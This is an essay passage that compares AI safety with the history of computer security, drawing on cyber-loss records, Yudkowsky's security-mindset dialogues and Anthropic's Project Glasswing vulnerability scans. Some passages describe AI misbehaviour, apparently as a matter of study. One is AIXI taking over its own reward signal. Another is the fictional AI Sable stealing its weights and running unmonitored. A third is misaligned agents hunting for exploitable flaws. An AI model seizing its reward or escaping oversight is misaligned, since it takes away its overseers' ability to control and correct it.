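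If Schneier is right that software is insecure mainly because customers wouldn't pay for better, decades of insecurity are weak evidence that security is too hard, and a frightened society might decide to pay for safer AI. Some of elspood's experience supports this. The best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders backed security work, and one employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. A pessimist can reply that AI companies compete as hard as software companies do, and that people may not be frightened enough to pay until after the first disaster.

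In *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Schneier warns about computers that act on the physical world. The book opens, according to one review, with someone hacking a car, a power supply and printers, including machines that print biological material. The consequences range from the deaths of several passengers to widespread damage. Schneier cites real attacks of this kind, by Russia on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. Many of his colleagues believe that only a vivid disaster, with large loss of life or property, will move lawmakers to act. If they are right, the process Odlyzko described, in which spending rises with losses, would start only after the losses had become too large to bear.

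### Why rare flaws matter

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a conversation between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who can't see why security should be harder than any other programming.

Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte of data. A kilobyte is about 8,000 binary digits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program do something its designer didn't intend, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. At a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Ordinary use would never reveal the flaw, but someone who understands the program and wants it to misbehave may be able to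 work out a bad input directly. David Litchfield found the SQL Server flaw by looking for flaws.

Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in facing a clever enemy. Coral says this is almost right, but that the difficulty comes from *optimisation*, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Yudkowsky can therefore apply the argument to AI. A system that searches hard for the best way to reach a goal may find options its designers never thought of, even if nobody built it to be hostile.

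Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* uses the example of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that tries to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition specifies. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, so the example shows only that a sensible-looking design can contain such a flaw.

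Yudkowsky admits that the comparison with security is imperfect, since an AI that turns out as intended is not an adversary. Critics add that the training process doesn't look for ways around its makers either. He replies, in effect, that building a system that isn't an adversary requires the same scrutiny as defending against one.

He also argues that security differs logically from ordinary engineering, because a bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. Surviving all the attacks so far is evidence that a system is secure, but it isn't proof, so success is harder to recognise as well as harder to achieve. Likewise, the internet's survival is good evidence that it can withstand the attacks people have attempted, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand attacks nobody has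 had the ability or patience to try.

### Seven hidden keys

MIRI's dialogue takes the phrase "security mindset" from Schneier and divides it into an easier and a harder skill. The easier one, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. In her example, an ordinary paranoid programmer hides a file of users' passwords, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral asks why he doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. It would add little protection, because anyone who can read two hidden places has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

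If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each of seven keys, he would find all seven one time in ten million. If a single trick revealed them all, and he had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, he would succeed one time in ten, however many keys there were.

The harder skill is removing the assumption that the attacker can't read the file. The computer can store a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but extremely hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file doesn't get the passwords, although he can still try to guess weak ones.

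This bears on Barak's expectation that AI safety will come from many overlapping layers. Coral wants one main defence that rests on very few assumptions. She accepts extra layers, and would hide the scrambled file as well, but she doesn't trust a row of weaker defences that might all fail together. Weak layers work quite well against human attackers, who vary a lot in skill and patience, because each layer stops some of them. They would add less protection against a single agent if getting past one layer meant it could probably get past the next.

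Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. When someone told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power very quickly, he answered that its designers shouldn't have to guess. They should build it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that nobody has to notice a problem and press a button in time. In his view, an AI that would hurt people if it were more powerful is in some sense already trying to hurt them and only lacks the ability. Developers who fix failures as they appear would tend to leave such a flaw alone because it has not yet caused a failure.

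Even so, Yudkowsky accepts that fixing bugs as they show up is sometimes right. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his character Coral says it is probably the best use of limited resources when a program isn't connected to the internet and can't destroy money, valuable data or people. She asks Amber, who has invested in drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries, whether the company could reimburse every customer if it lost everything in transit on a given day, and whether anyone will check paper receipts against the electronic records. Odlyzko could have recommended the same precautions. The two men therefore agree to some extent about the conditions under which muddling through is acceptable, but disagree about how much of the world meets them.

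Amber's company has none of these safeguards, and its founder is worried about competitors. Coral expects a secure version of something so new to take at least 50 percent longer to develop, or two years longer if that is less. She offers no data for this, but her further argument doesn't depend on data. A careless team that adopts a careful team's time-saving methods can work faster still by leaving out the care. The careless team therefore tends to finish first unless the careful one has much greater resources.

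### A cursed problem

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use computer security as a comparison again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about artificial superintelligence. On the book's website, *A Cursed Problem* describes the challenge as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without causing a catastrophe. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), the book's chapter "A Cursed Problem" compares this challenge to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers.

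Defects in a space probe often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. Steven Adler's review of the book gives the example of a Mars landing, whose conditions engineers can only approximate in tests. A runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor can happen too fast for its operators to stop. In computer security, the defences have to hold against every strange case an intelligent adversary might find, and with a superintelligence the adversary could be the system the engineers are trying to make safe. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity's present knowledge and skill are nowhere near sufficient, and they want an international treaty to stop the research.

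Computer security differs from the other two fields in a way that favours their argument. People who build probes and reactors expect failures to be very expensive, so they work slowly and test a great deal. Software companies got used to releasing products and fixing them later, because they usually could. AI developers have inherited their habits much more from software companies than from reactor engineers.

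Kraus finds the comparisons informative but not decisive, because AI has no clear precedent and one can choose analogies that make the problem look easier. He also asks why there should be a sharp boundary between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one powerful enough that a failure would be final. If there isn't one, developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth, and the dispute remains unresolved.

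The book also treats the internet as a place where an AI could operate. In its fictional story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and runs the copy where nobody is monitoring it. Kraus replies that Sable might struggle if AI companies and biological laboratories tightened their security. That is reasonable, but the companies would have to do it before they suffered any loss, and TJX's experience suggests that many wouldn't. elspood attaches less importance to security than Kraus does. An AI that can break into computers would find a takeover easier, but elspood thinks a sufficiently capable one would have other ways to escape, so better software security is probably not essential to survival.

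### The argument from habit

Together, these writers supply the parts of an argument that none of them makes in full. Companies fix the flaws people report, pay for protection against losses they will bear themselves, and hurry to release products before their competitors. In computer security, these habits left many flaws that did no harm for years because nobody exploited them. If developers bring the same habits to AI, they will leave flaws in the models and the networks around them. Most of these will seem harmless until there is an agent that can find them and has a reason to exploit them.

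This inference doesn't require alignment to be harder than software security. It does require that flaws remain and that the agent be much better at exploiting them than people have been. The premises can be set beside the optimistic ones:

1. The damage from the internet's insecurity has been tolerable, as the optimists say.
2. It was tolerable largely because human attackers left most flaws unused and because computers controlled little that could kill people. Odlyzko accepts much of this, but expects such limits to last.
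3. Companies often correct the failure they have seen and leave its cause alone, especially when other people bear the losses. AI developers face similar incentives, so they will leave serious flaws too. Optimists think companies and governments will do the necessary repairs in time.
4. A capable misaligned agent would search for the remaining flaws and find ones that ordinary use and human attackers had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing kinds of defence to hold it back.
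5. Layers of defence that work against people could fail together against such an agent. Barak expects them to hold as long as defenders have more capable AI than attackers.
6. The single-shot premise holds. OpenAI's case for gradual release assumes the opposite.
7. The habits that kept the internet usable would therefore probably not keep people safe from a sufficiently capable AI, and developers would have to solve the problem before building one.

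## What the record of losses does and does not show

Optimists and pessimists both accept that the damage from an insecure internet has been tolerable so far, but neither side has precise figures for it. The reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re keep databases of natural disasters that go back half a century, but War on the Rocks points out that no one keeps a similarly reliable record of computer attacks.

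### The worm years

The most complete attempt at a count, Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), identifies 24 incidents since 1998 that struck many victims at once and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion. Fourteen of them happened from 1998 to 2004 and account for $293 billion, or 82 percent. Healey, who relies on Johansmeyer, estimates that the worms of 1999 to 2004 cost over $250 billion. Two worms that spread by email, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, cost about $73 billion each. Slammer cost about $2 billion.

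Johansmeyer took his figures for these losses from published estimates, collecting 93 from 20 sources and choosing one for each event. Many of the sources were popular articles listing the worst viruses in history, which tend to copy one another. For eight events his only source was mi2g, a security firm that published no method and that other experts accused of spreading fear. For a 1998 virus, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billions". He settled on $1 billion and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". He acknowledges these weaknesses and invites other researchers to improve on his numbers.

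His choices also make the decline since 2004 look steeper than it may have been. Where estimates for the early worms diverged, he usually took one near the top of the range, but he took one near the bottom for two recent incidents. These were a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024, and MOVEit, a 2023 theft of data from many organisations through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Published figures for MOVEit ran as high as $15.8 billion, but he used $1 billion. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, explained that the high figures came from multiplying stolen records by a standard cost per record. By that method, one small reinsurer would have had a loss equal to nearly 80 percent of its yearly life and health premiums, but it had announced no such loss.

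The objection is sensible, but he had no comparable check on the early worms. Using the lowest estimates for the five disputed early worms and the highest for the two recent incidents reduces the total for 1998 to 2004 to about $176 billion, and its share of all losses to about 68 percent. The decline remains, although far more of the economy came to depend on computers in the meantime.

Johansmeyer would also probably benefit professionally if investors came to see cyber risk as manageable. In the slides for a talk, Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), he introduces himself as a reinsurance broker who studies how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance. His sources have the opposite bias, since security firms sell more when people are frightened.

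Even in 2003, the worst year, the five big worms cost about $67 billion in the money of the time, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $39 trillion the world produced. Losses on the whole list average about $13 billion a year over 27 years, or around 0.01 percent of what the world produces now. Johansmeyer prefers to compare them with natural disasters, which cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. His list leaves out attacks on a single organisation, such as the Equifax theft, and harms without a price, such as a foreign intelligence service reading the files of people with security clearances.

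### NotPetya

NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, was closer to the worm that Moore and colleagues had feared in 2003, because it destroyed data. It looked like *ransomware*, a program that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, but victims who paid could not get them back. It began in a Ukrainian tax program and reached at least 65 countries. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

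The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost, $10 billion, comes from the White House and spread through news reports. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer discarded both ends as outliers. In 2025 dollars he puts NotPetya at $13 billion, slightly below the average of $14.8 billion for the events on his list. The median event cost only about $5 billion. The average is much higher than the median because SoBig and MyDoom account for two-fifths of the total.

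Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its computers. Its staff improvised ways to take bookings while they reinstalled the network, and within weeks the company was working more or less normally. To rebuild, they needed an intact copy of the database of the network's users and machines. They found one in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack reached it.

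Johansmeyer argues that losses from computer attacks have a natural limit because people can reverse the damage. After Hurricane Ida, crews had to clear debris and make physical repairs at tens of thousands of separate places, while a company can reload software from a copy. Maersk's recovery supports his argument for cases where a copy survives. It also helped that NotPetya, like Slammer, was a fixed program. As far as anyone knows, nobody was hunting for the last copy or attacking the new network while Maersk's staff built it.

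### Everyday crime

In 2012 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and seven colleagues published the first systematic study of what cybercrime costs. Slides by one of them, Richard Clayton (2020), summarise its estimates. Tax and benefit fraud cost each person hundreds of dollars a year, and fraud that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars. Cybercrime in the narrow sense cost about ten cents, while people spent about $100 each defending themselves.

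Anderson and a slightly different team repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and got much the same result, although about half of all property crime had moved online by then. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, quoted the team's conclusion that it would be rational to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on response. He also cited Clayton's observation that payment fraud had risen, but by less than credit card sales.

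These findings fit Odlyzko's argument. But the ten cents is the cost of cybercrime to people who were already paying for defences, and nobody knows what it would have been without them. The second study also came out just before the surge in ransomware that began in 2020.

The newest official count for the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024 and $4.2 billion in 2020. The 2025 losses equal about 0.07 percent of American output. The count includes only what victims reported, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number never report. The Consumer Federation of America tried to include unreported losses and estimated a total of $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to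 Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is over seven times the FBI's figure and about half a percent of output. Estimates of the true total depend mostly on a guess about how much goes unreported.

Much of this money has little to do with software flaws. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of the losses to investment scams and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Ransomware accounts for only $32.3 million. Security Point Break (2026) reports the FBI's warning that this figure is often too low, because many victims leave out lost business and repairs. The gap could be large. Johansmeyer puts losses from the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, at $1.6 billion, about fifty times the ransomware losses reported to the FBI for all of 2025.

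Some of this damage is also repaired. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million. Banks can sometimes hold a payment, which is one of the ties to the physical world that Odlyzko thought offered protection.

Security companies' totals are much higher. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* cites one firm's estimate that cybercrime would cost $6 trillion a year by 2021, about 6 percent of world output. The FBI recorded $6.9 billion in American losses that year. Underreporting and losses outside the United States could explain part of this nearly 900-fold difference, but hardly all of it.

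### Thirty-eight years without a catastrophe

Pessimists worry about a catastrophe far larger than any loss in the record. The chance of such a loss is a *tail risk*. No such catastrophe has occurred in the 38 years since the Morris worm, the first to spread widely on the internet, appeared in November 1988.

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of 38 years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)³⁸. If *p* were 10 percent, a run that long would happen less than one time in fifty, so the record is good evidence that the danger has not been that high. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis that gives the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. Since (1 − *p*)³⁸ equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.076, a yearly chance of up to about 7.6 percent is compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next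 ten years is 1 − 0.924¹⁰, or about 55 percent.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 38 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 65% |
| 7.6% | 5% | 55% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 2% | 46% | 18% |
| 1% | 68% | 10% |

The 7.6 percent is an upper limit, and a yearly chance of zero fits the record even better. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple middle estimate. It treats every yearly chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at first, then updates on the 38 years without a catastrophe, which gives about a 20 percent chance of one within ten years. Someone with good reasons to think catastrophes unlikely would start from a lower chance and so get a lower estimate. Odlyzko's explanations of what held attackers back are such reasons, so they matter more to the optimistic case than the count of years alone.

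The count favors the optimists because it includes years like 1990, when an attack could not have done much harm to an economy that barely used the internet. If only the 28 years since 1998 count, the same calculation shows that the record is consistent with a yearly chance as high as 10 percent, or about two chances in three over the next decade. The count also leaves out near misses, such as the hidden way into many computers that an engineer noticed in the xz compression software in 2024 before it had spread widely.

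Even the 7.6 percent bound assumes that attackers stay the same, and they have already changed once. Healey describes the early ones as mostly amateurs who wanted amusement or bragging rights, or spies who operated rarely, and says that professional criminals and state agencies arrived in force in the mid-2000s. The internet survived that change, which is some evidence that it could survive another. But Healey expects AI that finds flaws to bring back a period when one widespread weakness can take down many organisations, as one did in 2003.

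Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, have tried to estimate the cost of one such change. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* draws on a risk model and a 2025 pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write exploits that now take elite skill, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra harm a year. That would be bad, but no worse than the worm years. However, the scenario covers only people with better tools, and a misaligned agent acting for itself would be a larger departure from the record.

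### Why past averages mislead

Losses that fell short of catastrophe are also evidence of how bad the next one might be. Cyber losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a loss falls so slowly as its size grows that a few huge losses can outweigh all the rest. If they instead clustered around a typical size, as people's heights do, a loss a hundred times the average would be practically impossible.

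Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, measuring each by the number of identities exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a *power law*, meaning that the chance of an incident reaching at least size *V* was proportional to 1/*V*ᵇ, with *b* = 0.7 ± 0.1. With this exponent, incidents that reach at least ten times a given size are about one-fifth as common as those that reach at least that size.

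Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about twice as much to the expected total as the step before it. If the pattern continued without limit, the average would be infinite. In a real record, the average keeps jumping upward as the record gets longer. With ten times as many incidents, the largest would typically be about 27 times as big, so the first decade's average is a very poor guide to the second decade's losses. Maillart and Sornette concluded that the total would grow faster than in proportion to time even if attacks became no more frequent. People would then think the internet was getting more dangerous, even though only more time had passed.

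The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the number of identities to steal is limited. Maillart and Sornette found that the maximum size of an incident rose with the size of the organisation. They also measured losses in identities rather than money, and the cost per record may fall as thefts get larger.

Later research has found similar patterns in financial losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches with recorded losses, and the average loss is about 47 times the median. Estimating total losses from the typical breach would therefore greatly understate them.

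Insurers worry most about incidents that hit many customers together. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents with at least two victims. They ranked these by number of victims, weighted for how many claims they had from each year, rather than by payouts, because policy limits hide the full loss. All four incidents from those years on Johansmeyer's list ranked in the top ten. A power law fitted the victim numbers, with an exponent equivalent to 0.74 on Maillart and Sornette's scale. This is close to Maillart and Sornette's own 0.7, even though they counted identities and Henderson and colleagues counted organisations. An exponent of 0.74 would also make the average infinite, though Henderson and colleagues do not discuss this.

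They nonetheless find their results encouraging. They expect an incident as large as MOVEit about every four years, one ten times as large every 28 years and one a hundred times as large every 206 years. Using a generous estimate of $2 billion for MOVEit's cost, they expect a $200 billion loss about once every two centuries. By comparison, five natural disasters in the past twenty years each cost more than $100 billion.

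The 206-year figure deserves little trust because it is the average of 10,000 estimates made by resampling the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also gives most weight to the estimates with the longest waits, so the average yearly chance must be higher than one in 206. Johansmeyer lists five worms between 2000 and 2004 that each cost more than $20 billion, ten times the value assigned to MOVEit, but under the model such an event would happen only once in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the historical losses came before 2005 and that victim counts translate only roughly into money. Both points are fair, but a model fitted to five quiet years would have badly underestimated losses in the early 2000s, just as one fitted to that period would have badly overestimated losses since.

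Giant losses may also be rarer than a power law implies. Two distributions that make them much rarer fitted the claims slightly better, though the difference was too small to be decisive. Henderson and colleagues also suggest that people's reactions could limit the largest losses. When news of NotPetya spread, companies that the malware had not yet reached switched off their computers by hand. This works only if the news travels faster than the attack, and Slammer spread too quickly for that.

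Johansmeyer advised Henderson and colleagues, so their paper is not a fully independent check on his optimism. But if their figures are roughly right, an ordinary computer attack is unlikely to ruin the world economy. A loss a thousand times MOVEit's would be $2 trillion, less than 2 percent of a year's world output. The extrapolation covers larger versions of past incidents, in which organisations lose data or can't operate for a while. An AI that prevented people from repairing anything would be a different kind of event, and a curve fitted to insurance claims can't give its probability.

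### Predictions that cannot fail

The pessimists also have a poor forecasting record. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has commissioned several scenarios of what a cyberattack might cost. A 2015 report estimated $243 billion to over $1 trillion for a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and a 2023 report estimated $3.5 trillion over five years for an attack on the global financial system. Shen (2017) reported on another scenario, which estimated $53 billion for a major attack on cloud computing, with a range of $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion. People often treat these scenarios as forecasts that an attack will happen, which they are not.

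Attackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine, but *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compared past power cuts and found that those caused by cyberattacks had been milder and easier to fix than people feared. Johansmeyer wrote that the expected sequence from attack to blackout to social chaos "lacks historical support". *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that no cyber operation has ever set off an unintended escalation between states. It credits restraint, arguing that China and Russia could do serious damage but would gain little from it, though this explanation covers only governments with something to lose.

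Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks there is a deeper problem than bad forecasts, because some security predictions can't be proved wrong. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from a point that Yudkowsky also makes, that surviving every attack so far doesn't prove a system secure. It follows that no evidence can disprove a prediction of an attack if the prediction has no deadline. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who predicts that such a password will be guessed can always answer that it hasn't happened yet.

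No observation can refute the claim that a security precaution is necessary, because doing so would require finding a system that lacks the precaution and will never be attacked. New evidence can therefore add to the list of necessary precautions but never remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Following it for a hundred accounts means memorising as much random information as there is in the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each precaution might be sufficient to stop some particular attack, but treating them all as necessary demands more than anyone can do.

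Herley's argument, though not about AI, also applies to the single-shot premise. He warns that a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so elastic that nobody can ever show it has been met. "A sufficiently capable AI" can be just as elastic. If a system fails and its developers recover, defenders of the premise can always reply that the system was not capable enough to count. To make the premise testable, they would have to specify in advance which capabilities they mean and what sort of failure they expect. The optimists' claim that repair will keep working is easier to test, but refuting it might take a catastrophe.

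A warning can be true even if no evidence could refute it, and Herley does not say that unproven precautions are worthless. Lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. If an attack strikes one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defence against it helps. If an event has never happened, they have no cases to compare.

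## Whether patching catches up with the flaws

The recorded losses come from years when finding a new flaw usually took a specialist such as David Litchfield. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws by the thousand. This could let defenders fix flaws before attackers use them, or it could leave the people who write and install patches too far behind to catch up.

Who is right depends partly on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, an attacker secretly knows ten of them, and defenders find and fix fifty. If both sides find flaws at random, the defenders will on average fix 10 × 50/*N* of the attacker's ten. If *N* is 100, the attacker loses five on average. If *N* is 10,000, the attacker will probably lose none.

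### How many flaws are left

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla used a public database of flaws to measure how quickly people found them in particular versions of four operating systems as those versions aged. If repairs were using up the supply of flaws, discoveries should have slowed down. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate had stayed constant.

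If the supply of flaws is that large, publishing one may do more harm than good, because it tells attackers about something they might never have found and many users will be slow to install the patch. Slammer fits this account quite well, since the worm's author exploited a flaw that Litchfield had found and announced. But Rescorla's data showed only that nobody had yet seen the supply shrink, not that it was endless.

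Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence that patching was reducing the number of flaws left in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay special attention to security. *Milk or Wine* (2006) traces the flaws people reported in it over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. About 62 percent of those flaws were already present in the first version studied. People reported these old flaws less often over time, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. But progress was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began. A project with less careful developers might improve more slowly still, or add new flaws faster than it removed old ones.

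RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, uses rarer data, more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the group discovered it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find only about 5.7 percent of such a collection in a year. This suggests a large supply of flaws, though the group's flaws may have stayed secret longer than a random sample would, because professionals probably prefer flaws that others are likely to overlook.

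AI tools make it less plausible that people find flaws independently of one another. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports a complaint that Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, made in May 2026. He said the core's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. If attackers use those tools too, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that they hold or would soon find. That would weaken Rescorla's objection to looking for flaws, but it would also make leaving a known flaw unrepaired more dangerous.

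### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software flaws and write working exploits without expert guidance. It kept the model from the public and gave about fifty organisations access, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

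Attackers can no longer use those 271 flaws against anyone who has updated Firefox. But if Mozilla had used only the older model until the model stopped finding flaws, Mozilla might have thought the browser had few left. Even a falling rate of discovery would be weak evidence about what a better tool might find, because the current tool may only be reaching its limit.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteer maintainers. The model reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to deserve a high or critical rating. If the rest were like those checked, the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

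By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day disclosure period remained and that it had probably missed some patches, but it accepted that the shortage of people to make repairs was a problem. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, so it leaves out the slow cases.

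All of this is Anthropic's account of its own model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none had led to patches, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable in capability. If he is right, Glasswing's figures are a guide to what many people can now do.

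### Six months later

The fairest comparison over time uses Anthropic's totals for flaws of every severity. The May totals below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), and the November totals come from Anthropic's public dashboard for the project (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
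| Flaws that reviewers confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November. The number without a known patch still tripled, because Anthropic sent out more than six reports for every patch that appeared. At the pace of the 164 days between those two counts, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. Reviewers had not yet looked at over 31,000 other possible flaws.

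Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked Anthropic's claims against its *ledger*, a public list that gradually reveals individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that he could find only 202 fixed flaws there, although the dashboard gave 421. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) put his November count at 217, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. The ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck sells information about flaws, so Garrity isn't a disinterested judge either, but anyone can repeat his count.

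Some of the maintainers' backlog may be less serious than it looks. In Garrity's comparison of findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Anthropic reported that 94.2 percent of findings were valid in November, but that figure counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as valid, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

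The disclosure deadline is also harder to enforce at this scale. When Litchfield set a date for his conference talk, Microsoft had one set of flaws to fix and good reason to hurry. In June 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past its own 90-day limit, and that 168 more would soon reach it. Publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws on schedule puts users at risk, but repeatedly extending the deadline gives makers less reason to fix them.

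Companies that repair their own code seem to be doing much better. Anthropic said in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about a hundred a day. Known patches from the open-source scan averaged about three a day over the following months. This is partly because a company can order its own staff to fix a flaw, whereas an outside finder has to convince a volunteer. Muddling through may therefore work very differently for Firefox and for a small library that thousands of companies use without paying anyone to maintain it.

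### What reached curl

The open-source project curl, whose code moves data over the internet, has about thirty billion installations, by the estimate of its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In April, Stenberg (2026) suggested that the age of the flaws people fixed could show whether they were running out of flaws to find. If AI tools could find nearly everything, maintainers would soon be fixing only recent mistakes. The graphs in his *Approaching zero bugs?* had not started to fall, and he concluded that curl was not close to running out of flaws, though he warned that a single project was weak evidence.

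In November Anthropic's automatic scanning service sent Stenberg 45 vulnerability reports at once. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and his colleagues accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs that didn't affect security, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 reports, or 91 percent, identified a real fault, which is close to Anthropic's share of valid findings in May, but only one in nine described a vulnerability.

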